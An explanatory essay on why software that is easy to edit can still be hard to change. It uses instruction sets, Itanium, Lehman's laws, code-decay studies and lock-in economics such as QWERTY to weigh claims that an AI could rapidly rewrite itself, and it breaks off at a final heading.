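# Is software easily changed? Legacy lock-in, ARM, Itanium and how fast an AI could rewrite itself

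## What is being claimed when software is called easy to change?

Software is the set of instructions that tell a computer's processor, the chip that carries out calculations, what to do. Programmers keep these instructions in text files, and anyone with access to a file can change a line in seconds. Brooks (1987) called software "infinitely malleable" in *No Silver Bullet*, a much-cited essay on why software projects run late. He contrasted it with buildings, where people ask for fewer changes because everyone understands that changes are expensive.

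Yet some of the designs that software depends on are very old. Most personal computers and servers use x86, a processor design that Intel introduced in 1978. Phones use ARM, which dates from 1985; *Arm's software chief sees human language as the new way to program* (2026) lists Macs, iPhones and every other major smartphone line among the products built on designs from Arm, the company behind it. *How long will x86 endure*, an article in the newsletter The Chip Letter, notes that buyers can still get chips compatible even with the 6502 and the Z80, which peaked forty years ago and never sold nearly as well as x86. The trade publication The Next Platform attributes this persistence to the amount of existing software. The world runs on trillions of lines of code maintained by tens of millions of programmers, it says, and nobody can change all of it at once, or even over decades.

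A program can be edited quickly, yet a forty-year-old design can still be in use. How both can be true matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Because an AI is software, some people conclude that it could quickly rewrite itself into something far more capable. Others answer that large software systems are much harder to change than they look. Both arguments depend on what changing a program involves.

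### One program, two processors

Suppose an online shop adds a delivery charge of 5 to every order. In the programming language C, the rule might read:

`int total(int price) { return price + 5; }`

This is source code, the text that programmers write. A processor cannot run it. It runs machine code, a string of numbers that stand for very simple commands such as "add" or "return". A program called a compiler turns source code into machine code, and the result depends on the processor that will run it. Here is what a compiler typically produces from that one line, for x86-64 (the 64-bit extension of x86, which AMD introduced) and for 64-bit ARM:

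| | x86-64 | 64-bit ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Machine code, in hexadecimal | 8d 47 05 c3 | 00 14 00 11 c0 03 5f d6 |
| Length | 4 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Effect | add 5 to the price, return the result | add 5 to the price, return the result |

In the x86-64 version, the delivery charge appears as 05. In the ARM version it is in the byte 14, which is hexadecimal for 20, because ARM's format places the number two binary digits further along. The two programs do the same job but have nothing else in common. An ARM processor given the four x86 bytes would treat them as a single command that it doesn't support, and stop with an error.

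That repertoire, the list of commands a processor accepts and their numerical codes, is its instruction set architecture, or instruction set. Engineers can redesign the circuits and programmers can write whatever they like, as long as both keep to the list. The list changes slowly. In *Jim Keller*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Keller, a chip designer, gives x86 and ARM as examples of instruction sets that stay stable for relatively long periods. Every x86-64 processor since the first ones in 2003 has accepted the bytes 8d 47 05 c3 and returned the price plus 5, although the circuits that do the adding have changed many times. This is backward compatibility, the ability of a new system to run what people made for the old one.

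A shop that has the source code can move to ARM by running a different compiler. A shop that bought only the machine code cannot, and must either go back to the seller or find a way of converting one processor's commands into another's. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025), an account of how Google added Arm support to a codebase of several billion lines written for x86, traces the old belief that such conversion is the main obstacle to the days when vendors shipped machine code and kept the source to themselves. Where the source is open, things look different. Debian, a free operating system, made the newer instruction set RISC-V one of its official architectures only in 2023, and 98% of its software packages already build for it. ("Build" means that the compiler finishes its work. Whether the resulting program then behaves as it should is another matter.)

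### Four things that "change" can mean

If the shop's owner raises the delivery charge to 6, only one character of the text has to be replaced. Software would be as easy to change as its reputation suggests if changing it meant only editing the text.

The owner, though, cares about the text only as a means to a certain behaviour. To produce that behaviour, the programmer has to know whether the charge should be 6 on every order or only on heavy ones, and whether the program counts in dollars or in cents. Brooks thought the main difficulty of software lay in specifying, designing and testing what the program should do. He considered writing it down a minor task, and called mistakes of syntax "fuzz" compared with mistakes of conception. This was a practitioner's judgement that he did not measure, but it fits the example well enough, since a programmer can make the edit without a typing error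 and still charge the wrong customers. The difficulty is greater with an AI, because nobody can state in a line or two what "better" would be. An edit might make a general-purpose system better at mathematics but worse at translation, and its makers will find out only if they test both.

Changing the charge can also affect the shop's other programs. Suppose a separate program handles refunds, and works out what a customer paid for the goods by subtracting 5 from the total. When the charge becomes 6, every refund is too large by 1. No error message appears, and the programmer who edited the charge may not know that the refund program exists. When one part relies on how another behaves, engineers call it a dependency. Brooks argued that a program's complexity grows faster than its size because its parts mostly interact in nonlinear ways. He also argued that much of the complexity comes from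 interfaces that other people designed, which no redesign of the program can simplify. Cory Doctorow draws a similar distinction in *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026). For him, writing code means making something that runs well, while software engineering also takes in the systems that feed data to a program, those that receive data from it, and the eventual retirement of the kind of computer it runs on.

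Finally, other people may have to accept the change. If a thousand other shops have installed the shop's software, the new version has no effect there until they install it, and some will have built their own tools around the old one. Deleting code can also affect people who rely on it. *The push to save Itanium* (Corbet, 2023) describes how the developers of the Linux operating system removed support for Itanium, a processor design with few remaining users, and upset a small group who still depended on it and hoped for its return. Corbet concluded that adding code to the core of Linux is relatively easy and that removing it tends to be much harder.

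These changes differ in what makes them hard, as well as in how hard they are. Faster typing only speeds up editing the text. Better tests help with changes to behaviour and to dependencies, provided someone knows the dependencies exist. Neither gives a customer a reason to switch. A claim that software is easy or hard to change is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of change is meant.

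### The argument and the reply

The idea of a program that improves itself is about as old as computing. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls it a dream of computer scientists since the field began, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the expected result its usual name, an intelligence explosion. In plain steps, the argument runs:

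1. An AI is software.
2. Anyone with access to software can edit it quickly.
3. An AI that programs as well as its makers could therefore edit itself.
4. Each improved version would be better at making the next improvement.
5. So an AI could quickly rewrite itself, and the gains would compound.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparing software with people. A program's instructions are in a file that can be edited, whereas no one can open a human brain, find the part responsible for poor reasoning and correct it.

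The argument is weakest between the second step and the fifth. Text can be edited quickly, but for an AI to "rewrite itself", the new version has to be more capable and everything it relies on has to still work, and fast editing guarantees neither. "Rewrite itself" can also mean either modifying the system the AI is running on or building a replacement. The developer Anthropic uses the second meaning in *When AI builds itself*, which defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, is not inevitable, and could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

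The reply is that more and more work depends on a system's early decisions as it grows, so anyone who revises those decisions must redo that work. The economist Robin Hanson defends a general hypothesis of this kind in *Why Does Software Rot?*, against objections from the computer scientist Lemire (2015). Past some point, a design may stay in use because the trouble of replacing it would outweigh the benefits of a better one, a state known as lock-in. The reply uses two processor designs as examples. ARM is still widely used after four decades. Intel and Hewlett-Packard developed Itanium as a fresh start, and many analysts expected it to replace x86, but it failed to do so. The reply's conclusion is that if companies of that size could not replace an instruction set, an AI should expect similar trouble with its own foundations.

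An early version of the exchange, which mentions neither ARM nor Itanium, appears in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that Edge published in 2000. Lanier describes colleagues who grant that an AI might be stuck with Linux, but who expect a neural network running on top of it to grow until it has a flash of insight and rewrites its own operating system. He answers that complex systems form layers that change at different speeds. The slow layers protect the fast ones, as an operating system protects the applications that run on it. But the slow layers usually determine the character of the whole system, and in every example he knew of, a layer that could change fast could not change very much. Germs quickly develop resistance to a drug but would still need a very long time to evolve into owls. Java applets, small programs that ran inside web pages, could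 be written quickly but looked much alike.

These are illustrations of a possible trade-off, and Lanier says only that it might be inherent. The software half has also aged. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, a post from 2026, describes how a developer used several AI models to write the core of an operating-system kernel, the program that shares out memory and processor time among all the others. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, took it from nothing to a working start-up in 38 minutes. The title overstates the result, which was a new kernel organised like the one in Windows, running on emulated hardware. Still, this is the layer that Lanier counted as slow, and a model wrote it in less than an hour. The kernel passed its own tests, but the post leaves open what would have to be true before anyone trusted it, which matters because a fault in a kernel undermines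 the security of everything that runs above it. The kernel was also new, so no programs written by other people over the years depended on it.

The disagreement is about whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because the difficulty is part of what software is, a question Lanier raised. A programmer that makes fewer mistakes and never tires would largely escape the problem if people are the cause, but an AI would still face it if large systems of interlocking parts are slow to rearrange no matter who does it. Lanier found some support for the second possibility in the fact that evolution has always been slow too, though he called this support metaphorical. He also suspected that some bad habits might persist with non-human programmers. Planning ahead to make a later programmer's work easier takes time, and anyone under pressure to deliver will be tempted to skip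 it.

### From processors to AI

ARM and Itanium are unusual evidence in this dispute because both cases concern the interface between software and chips. An instruction set is useful largely because it stays the same. Vast numbers of people write programs to fit it, and a company that wants to replace it needs their cooperation. Itanium's makers produced working processors that ran both Windows and Linux, but their main failure was that adoption fell short of their plans. The Next Platform argues that owners of old Windows Server programs will refuse to move to Arm because they remember Itanium. That is good evidence about customers, but much weaker evidence about an AI laboratory, which can replace its own training program without asking other firms to rewrite theirs.

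An AI could also improve a great deal without changing the instruction set. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which tries to model this process, uses "software" to mean every source of AI progress except additional computing power: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes), the ordinary programs that supply a model's tools and memory, and techniques that let it reason for longer before answering. Instruction sets are not on the list. According to *Arm's software chief sees human language as the new way to program*, queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all pass through an Arm-based chip at some point, so an instruction set first designed in the 1980s did not prevent anyone from building those systems on top of it. If anything, a fixed instruction set helps, because whoever writes software for it does not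 need to worry about the hardware underneath.

None of this refutes the reply, which could be made with better-chosen cases. AI systems have interfaces of their own, and businesses build products around them. But anyone arguing from lock-in has to show which parts of an AI are like a chip's instruction set, in that so much other work depends on them that replacing them is impractical.

The original argument also has a gap here, because what a modern AI does depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets in a neural network. Nobody wrote those numbers as lines of text that a programmer, human or not, could read and correct. Improving them generally requires more training, and finding a better way to train requires experiments. Forethought's model therefore includes both the mental work of designing new algorithms and the computing power to test them as inputs to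 software progress. Automating AI research multiplies only the mental work, so a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow down even an AI with no legacy code.

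## Do programs get harder to change as they grow?

The lock-in reply depends on the assumption that a program becomes harder to change as more work accumulates on it. Many programmers would agree, but the assumption needs an explanation because software doesn't wear out. A program that runs on the same machine and does the same job will behave in thirty years exactly as it does today, so age itself wouldn't make it harder to change.

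### How one change leads to others

The usual explanation is that a program gathers dependencies as it grows. The online shop's refund program relied on a delivery charge of 5, which was a reasonable dependency that a careful programmer might have written down. Other dependencies arise by accident. Suppose the shop prices all its goods in multiples of 10, so that every total ends in 5, and the bookkeeper's script treats any other final digit as a typing error. When the charge becomes 6, the script rejects every order, although nobody had promised that totals would end in 5.

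Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's law, after their colleague Hyrum Wright. Once an interface, the point where one piece of software uses another, has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its developers promise in the documentation. The standard example is the hash table, which stores a collection so that a program can look things up quickly. A programmer who puts in apple, banana and carrot may get them back as carrot, apple and banana. Most programmers know that this order is arbitrary, yet some still write programs that work only with the order they happened to see. According to *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, even a giant warning in the documentation doesn't stop them. Some programming languages therefore shuffle the order on purpose, but some programs now depend on the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers.

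How much work a change causes depends on how far it spreads through these dependencies. Suppose that each change to one part of a program forces, on average, r changes to other parts, and that each of those forces r more. The expected total, counting the first change, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), as long as r is below 1.

| Further changes forced by each change (r) | Expected total number of changes |
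|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 | no limit |

At r = 1, each fix leads to one more on average, and the total grows without limit. The total rises faster as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a change, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A program could therefore become steadily more entangled for years without anyone noticing much, and then become very hard to change within a short time.

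The formula treats every part alike, but parts of real programs differ in how much depends on them. In the shop's software, few things depend on the colour of a button, while nearly everything depends on the format in which the shop stores its orders. We can write r as the number of parts that rely on the one being changed, multiplied by the chance that each will have to change with it. If 30 parts rely on the order format, and a typical edit to the format has a 3% chance of forcing a change in each, r is 0.9 and the expected total is 10.

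Programmers can lower both numbers by dividing a program into modules, groups of code that the rest of the program may use only through a small, declared interface. If only 10 parts use the order format directly, while the other 20 go through a module that hides it, r falls to 0.3 and the total to about 1.4. Hyrum's law limits how well this works, because a module's users may come to rely on anything they can observe about it, which usually includes how fast it runs.

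Tests can catch unintended changes. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book on managing large software projects, Brooks wrote that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another. He gave no data for this range, but if it is right, removing one defect for good takes between 1.25 and 2 fixes on average. Brooks explained that a defect shows up as a local failure even when its causes and effects extend across the system, and that the person fixing it is often a junior programmer who did not write the code. His remedy was to rerun every earlier test after each fix, which he called very costly. Suppose a fix has a 40% chance of introducing a new defect, and tests catch three in four of those before release. For customers, r then drops from 0.4 to 0.1. But tests protect only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and the shop's programmers have no test for the bookkeeper's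 script.

If one edit takes a given time, the whole job takes that time divided by 1 − r. A programmer who works ten times faster than another therefore takes as long in a program where r is 0.9 as the slower one takes where r is 0. If r is 1, the job never ends, however fast the programmer works. The same holds for AI agents that write code, unless they use some of their speed to reduce r.

### OS/360 and Lehman's laws

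Brooks had in mind OS/360, the operating system whose development he managed for IBM's System/360 mainframes in the 1960s. Two IBM researchers, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady, studied its successive releases. Brooks reports that they found the number of modules grew linearly with the release number, while the number affected by each release grew exponentially. Exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth, so this trend could continue only until every release affected every module. Maintainers also spent less of their effort over time on flaws in the original design and more on flaws that earlier fixes had introduced. Brooks concluded that a step back would eventually cancel each step forward, which is the case r = 1, and that only a complete redesign would then help.

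Lehman formulated eight laws over about twenty years. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* applies them to what he called E-type programs, which solve a problem or do a job in the real world.

| Law | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | People must keep adapting a program they use, or it will satisfy them less and less. |
| 2. Increasing complexity | A program becomes more complex as it changes, unless someone works to prevent this. |
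| 3. Self-regulation | Measures of the program and of its development settle into regular statistical patterns. |
| 4. Conservation of organisational stability | The average rate of effective work stays the same over the program's life. |
| 5. Conservation of familiarity | Successive releases contain about the same amount of new material. |
| 6. Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied. |
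| 7. Declining quality | Users see a program as getting worse unless its maintainers rigorously adapt it to its changing surroundings. |
| 8. Feedback system | Development involves feedback at many levels, and attempts to improve it must take this into account. |

Together, the first, second and sixth laws imply that maintainers must divide their effort between making the changes users demand and reducing the complexity those changes add. Lehman inferred that growth slows as a program ages, however managers divide the work. He assumed that resources are always limited, so very cheap programming labour would weaken the inference. But the fourth law suggests that extra labour might help less than expected. Lehman thought that useful effort depended partly on the program, whose complexity acts rather like inertia in a mechanical system. He also cited Brooks's observation that adding people can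 lower output because they have to communicate.

None of the laws implies that a program must become unchangeable. Under the second, complexity increases unless work is done to maintain or reduce it. The original 1974 wording of the first, quoted in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, 2013), was that a system in use keeps changing until replacing or restructuring it becomes more economical.

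The evidence behind the laws is thin. Critics objected that Lehman's analysis was not statistically significant, and that he might have been describing IBM or the 1970s more than software in general. Lehman replied that he had never claimed to derive the laws from statistical models. He had studied about five systems, with some twenty data points at best, and he admitted that he called his findings laws partly because of strong intuition. He also said that data from the other systems supported the OS/360 findings, or at least did not contradict them. The laws are best read as one man's generalisations from watching a few large programs closely for a long time.

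### The exchange between Hanson and Lemire

Robin Hanson makes the broader claim that a system that adapts to one context tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next. His *Why Does Software Rot?* lists brains, species, individual cells and product designs alongside software as examples. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, Daniel Lemire restated the idea as "Hanson's law of computing", under which any software system, including an advanced intelligence, is bound to decline. That is stronger than Hanson's claim, which describes only a tendency.

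Lemire agrees that old programs fail, but he blames neglect. When nobody maintains a program, the systems around it change until it no longer works with them, and programmers call this bit rot. Hanson thinks maintenance itself damages programs. If he is right, an AI might have to limit how much it learns in order to keep working for a long time.

Lemire's main counterexample was Linux. Linus Torvalds wrote the first version to run a Unix-like system on PCs with Intel's 386 processor, and by 2015 Linux ran on phones, routers and supercomputers. It had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, who were adding millions of lines a year. The web server Apache had received so many patches that its name is a pun on the word. Lemire programmed in Java with a library that dated from 1998 or earlier and had, he said, become more flexible with each update. He also pointed to start-ups,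 which build on old databases and web servers without rewriting them first, something they could not do if old software had become inflexible.

Lemire's explanation was modularity. When a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may have only a few thousand lines, and a programmer can ignore the millions of other lines. Tests and version control, which keeps a record of every edit, also help. He thought that many programmers who insist on starting from scratch do so because writing code is more fun than reading it.

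Hanson answered by distinguishing architecture from content. Content is whatever people can add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else, though he allows for a spectrum between them. An architecture becomes harder to change as it grows and as people fit more content to it. In the shop, a new product is content. The assumption that every price is in one currency is architecture, because the checkout, the refunds and the accounts all rely on it. In the ripple formula, r is close to 0 for content and may be close to 1 for architecture.

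On this view, Linux, Apache and Java grew old and large because they kept their core designs, which happened to suit a stable problem. A job that needs a different core design usually needs a new program. Lemire had conceded that some companies were replacing Oracle's database, which was not designed to run on thousands of cloud servers. Hanson saw this as an architecture that no longer matched its environment. He added that the vanity of young programmers could not explain why people start new systems so often.

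Hanson's answer accounts for the examples, but it risks being circular if the only evidence that an architecture suited the problem is that the system lasted. To test the idea, someone would have to say in advance which features of Linux count as its core, and Hanson does not. In the comments under his post, Lemire guessed that very little of the original Linux code survives. If he is right, the part of Linux that has lasted cannot be the code itself.

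A reader named Alex, in the same comments, argued that Linux had become less flexible. Early on, a programmer who disliked an interface could just change it, but now there are hundreds of device drivers to consider, many installed copies that nobody will upgrade, and thousands of programmers who expect the old behaviour. Lemire replied that people now use Linux for purposes Torvalds could not have imagined, and that keeping old interfaces is a choice, and companies such as Apple often drop them. Alex was judging flexibility by how easily someone can change the system's foundations, while Lemire was judging it by how many jobs the system can do. A program can become able to do more jobs while its foundations get harder to change, and the same could happen to an AI.

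Both sides accept that modules help, so much depends on whether a program stays modular. Hanson notes in *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, a blog post on decay in general, that owners can keep a car or a building going indefinitely by replacing worn parts, but that complex systems such as firms rarely adapt in ways that produce neat, replaceable parts. Andre Vellino, another of Lemire's commenters, described a similar problem in Nortel's software for telephone exchanges, where almost everything came to depend on everything else. Programmers there often made a new feature by copying a colleague's old one and changing the bits they understood. A director compared cleaning up the code to changing the wheels on a moving lorry. Vellino still expected that really smart software capable of building new systems would avoid or solve the problem.

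Such copying is an example of technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later by taking shortcuts now. Lemire describes it as adapting software quickly without solid tests, documentation or design, and then leaving it alone because it works. Machine-learning systems also accumulate debt through their data. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, which summarises a 2025 interview with Hanson, distinguishes debt, which a team can remove, from rot, which builds up even in clean code. "Large systems that have been modified end up harder to modify," Hanson said. In his view, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and replacing an old system piece by piece only delay the problem. According to the summary, he thinks very few systems last 40 or 50 years without a complete replacement.

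Hanson doesn't think this is a disaster. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), the podcast's notes on the interview, he compares software to firms. Half the companies in the S&P 500 share index were not in it twenty years ago, and he thinks the economy stays healthy because new firms keep replacing old ones. If software works the same way, programs that decay slow progress only to the extent that they are expensive to replace.

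Google's engineers describe how avoiding change also makes software rigid. A team's first big upgrade is painful because the code is full of assumptions nobody has had to question, the people doing the work have no experience of it, and several years of changes arrive at once. Many teams then decide never to upgrade again. Google advises upgrading often, so that each step is small and staff get practice, and believes many of its own projects can now keep up with changes indefinitely. This supports Lemire, though someone has to fund the continual upgrades.

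### Measurements of code decay

Lemire argued to Hanson that if updates damage software, it should be possible to measure a program's "age", and heavily developed programs should age faster than rarely changed ones. Lemire expected the opposite. Sixteen years earlier, in *Does Code Decay?*, Eick, Graves and colleagues (1999) had tried to measure this in the software of a telephone exchange. The software was unusually well suited to the study because a database held every edit from fifteen years of work by more than 10,000 developers. They counted code as decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it took and the quality of the result.

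They analysed one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files, which developers had edited about 130,000 times. Each edit belonged to a modification request, a piece of work assigned to a developer, and the researchers tracked the probability that a request touched more than one file. It fell while the subsystem was new, reached a low of under 2% in 1989, and then climbed to over 5% by 1996. Hanson would expect this rise, but nearly 95% of requests still touched a single file. These figures understate how far a whole task spread, since a task could involve several requests and a new feature typically took hundreds of tasks.

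The team also examined whether the modules stayed separate. They drew a map that placed modules close together if developers had often changed them in the same request. At the end of 1988 the map showed two separate clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. The distance between the clusters, relative to their own spread, was 6.43. It fell to 3.77 a year later and to 3.56 by 1996, when no separate clusters were visible. This is the best evidence in the study against relying on modularity alone, because the designers had meant to keep those parts independent and later work tied them together. Over 90% of the drop came in the first year, though, which looks more like the effect of particular new features than of slow decay.

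One cause the researchers describe closely fits Hanson's idea of architecture. The original designers of telephone exchanges assumed that a subscriber's phone stayed in one place. Mobile phones broke that assumption, and supporting them required difficult changes that made later changes difficult too.

To study quality, the researchers predicted which modules would have the most faults over the following two years. The best predictor was a module's history of changes, with large and recent changes counting most. Once that history was included, the module's size, its complexity and the number of developers who had worked on it did not improve the predictions. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998), an account of the same modelling, likewise concludes that a record of changes is generally more useful for predicting faults than measurements of the code itself. A large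 module that nobody touches is therefore not especially risky, and the damage comes from changes, which supports Hanson. But in the same model, the influence of a change falls by slightly more than half each year, so the effect on faults was temporary.

Effort is the most direct measure of difficulty, but the evidence on it is the weakest. The developers had recorded their hours only for whole features, so Eick and colleagues had 54 cases to study. Features that required changes to more files took more work, and a formula based on this and other measures accounted for 38% of the variation in effort, a result Eick and colleagues called suggestive. They also cited an earlier study of business programs in which complexity, modularity and frequency of change together explained only 12% of the variation in how often the programs needed repair.

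The researchers concluded that the code had decayed, but they found no sign of dramatic or widespread decay. After fifteen years the exchange was a successful product, and its developers could still add features. The researchers expected every sufficiently large project to decay to some extent, and had heard anecdotes of systems that nobody could change anymore. A program that reaches that state is unlikely to leave fifteen years of orderly records, so a study of this kind will tend to miss the worst cases.

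A second line of research measures how far a change could spread through a program. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin compared Linux with the web browser Mozilla. They represented each program as a grid with one row and one column for every file, and marked each cell where one file depends on another. Following the chains of marks shows which files a change might reach. In a chain of four files, where each depends on the one before, a change to the first can reach all four, a change to the second can reach three, and so on, for a total of 10 out of 16 possible combinations. Removing just the middle dependency splits the chain into two separate pairs and lowers the total to 6.

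The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux. Its developers then reorganised the code specifically to improve this, and it became more modular than Linux. So a program's structure does not have to deteriorate, and a team that sets out to improve it can improve it greatly, as Lemire would expect. This does not prove that the improvement lasts, or that the developers could have given the browser a fundamentally different design as easily.

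Making a program more modular helps most when nobody knows what the program will have to do next. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin's *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* describes this benefit as option value, because a modular design lets people make changes that its designers never specified. But a team can reorganise only the code it controls. Mozilla's developers could cut dependencies between their own files, whereas the maintainers of a widely used interface cannot edit the programs that other people have built on it.

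## Why do people keep an old design when a better one exists?

The owners of those programs have to decide whether to follow a change, and many keep the old design even though they agree that the new one is better. Economists give two main reasons, switching costs and network effects. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the research, distinguishes them by what a purchase has to be compatible with. Buyers face switching costs when it has to work with their own earlier purchases, and network effects when it has to work with what other people use.

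### What one firm pays to move

Take a haulage company that runs its scheduling software on an old type of server. A newer type, with a different instruction set, would save it $40,000 a year. To use the new servers, the company would have to spend $120,000 on porting its software (adapting it to the new machines) and $30,000 on retraining staff. It would also lose a route-planning program that exists only for the old servers, and a substitute costs $50,000. Moving makes sense if

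yearly gain × years of use > porting + retraining + lost compatibility.

The right-hand side comes to $200,000, so the company should move if it expects to use the new servers for more than five years. Eight years of savings would come to $320,000. (Money saved later is worth less than money saved now. At an interest rate of 8%, those eight years of savings are worth about $230,000 today, which still covers the move, but only just.)

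A new competitor with no software to port would choose the new servers for any saving, even if they would be a poor purchase for an established firm. Waiting makes the established firm's position worse. If its software grows by half over the next three years, porting will cost $180,000, and the move will take six and a half years to pay for itself.

### What other users add

Many designs become more valuable as more people use them. Suppose a design is worth a + bn per year to each user, where a is its value to someone who uses it alone, n is the number of other users, and b is the value each of them adds. They may add it directly, by exchanging files, or indirectly, by attracting people who write software for the design, as x86's users do. If a rival design is better by d, the first person to switch would give up a + bn and get a + d. Nobody switches while d is less than bn, even if switching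 takes no money or effort.

With b = 1, n = 100 and d = 20, the first mover gains 20 and loses 100, but if all 101 users moved together, each would be better off by 20. Once k of the others have moved, staying is worth a + 100 − k and moving is worth a + 20 + k, so moving is better when k is more than 40. The rival design needs 41 people who will accept a temporary loss or who trust the rest to follow. A company that uses a design only internally can avoid the problem by ordering everyone to move on the same day.

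People who can foresee each other's choices may also escape an old design. Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed that firms with complete information and identical preferences would not get stuck with an inferior standard. When the firms decide in turn, the last will switch if all the others have, the one before it can count on that, and so on back to the first, which can safely switch. If the firms are unsure what the others want, the first to switch might end up alone, so all of them may keep the old standard.

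### How chance can pick the winner

In the example, the old design simply got there first. The economist Brian Arthur asked what happens when two new designs compete from the start. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, had users arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them lean towards design A and half towards B. Each picks whichever is worth more at that moment, and keeps it. With invented numbers, the values might be:

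| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To users who lean towards A | 10 + number of A users | 6 + number of B users |
| To users who lean towards B | 6 + number of A users | 12 + number of B users |

At first every user follows their own leaning, and we assume they also do so in a tie. A's lead therefore goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. Once A gets 7 users ahead, newcomers who lean towards B choose A too, so its lead only grows. B wins in the same way if it gets 5 ahead. By the standard formula for such random walks, A wins 5 times in 12, or about 42% of the time, and the contest takes 35 users on average to settle. B is the better design for the population as a whole, since its starting value averages 9 against A's 8, but A can still win even though every user makes the best choice available.

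A small subsidy cannot reverse the result. If A has 100 users and B has none, someone who leans towards B would need a subsidy of more than 94 to choose it. Arthur (1983) described an earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and wrote that a subsidy large enough to work would shift the whole market to one design and drive out the other. He contrasted this with designs that gain nothing from extra users, where chance events average out and each design ends up with about half the market.

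Arthur deliberately kept his model simple. In it, users cannot wait, and they don't consider who will join later. Nobody owns either design or sets its price. The advantage of having more users never levels off, and Arthur noted that if it did, both designs could survive.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the assumption about ownership. An owner who knows that a design will be worth more once it has many users can pay early users to join and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis reworked another of Arthur's examples, in which A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B improves faster. They calculated that with 100 eventual users, A's owner could afford to spend up to 1,450 on attracting users and B's owner up to 2,090, so B should win. Their argument works well for patented products with rich,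 far-sighted owners, but less well for a convention that nobody owns, such as the order of the letters on a keyboard.

### The QWERTY dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the standard real-world example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, had rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars. Some of these used a layout called Ideal, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

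David's explanation was touch typing, which developed on Remington's layout in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that employers had. By then, changing a keyboard was cheap and retraining a typist was not, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout meant to be faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Keeping the old layout despite such a return would badly violate the switching rule, and David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system.

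*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, gives the details for a general audience. In a Navy study of the two layouts, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was a naval officer at the time, and by one expert's account he ran the experiment himself.

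That expert, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the mid-1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. A 1973 study of six typists at Western Electric was more favourable to Dvorak, with a gain of 2.6% after 104 hours of training, but it had no comparison group, and people also get faster at QWERTY with practice. Even if Dvorak caused the whole gain, someone who types for 400 hours a year would save only about ten hours a year, so it would take ten years to make up the training time.

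These samples are tiny and do not prove that QWERTY is the best layout. The debate also continues. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability calculations to test several claims about the keyboard's origins, and sided with David and Arthur. But the claim that keeping QWERTY was a large and obvious mistake rested on the ten-day payback, and the Navy's method does not support that figure.

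Learners' choice of keyboard is better evidence than trained typists', because learners have no old habit to give up. Farrell and Klemperer suppose that QWERTY is 5% slower and that typing takes up a fifth of a typist's working time. A learner who chooses QWERTY then gives up about 1% of earnings, so either compatibility with other people's keyboards is worth at least that much or the real loss is smaller. Farrell and Klemperer favor the first explanation and infer that network effects can be strong even where they look trivial. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that computer users can reprogram their keyboards for almost nothing but rarely switch, which they take as a sign that other layouts offer little.

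### Do large gains get through?

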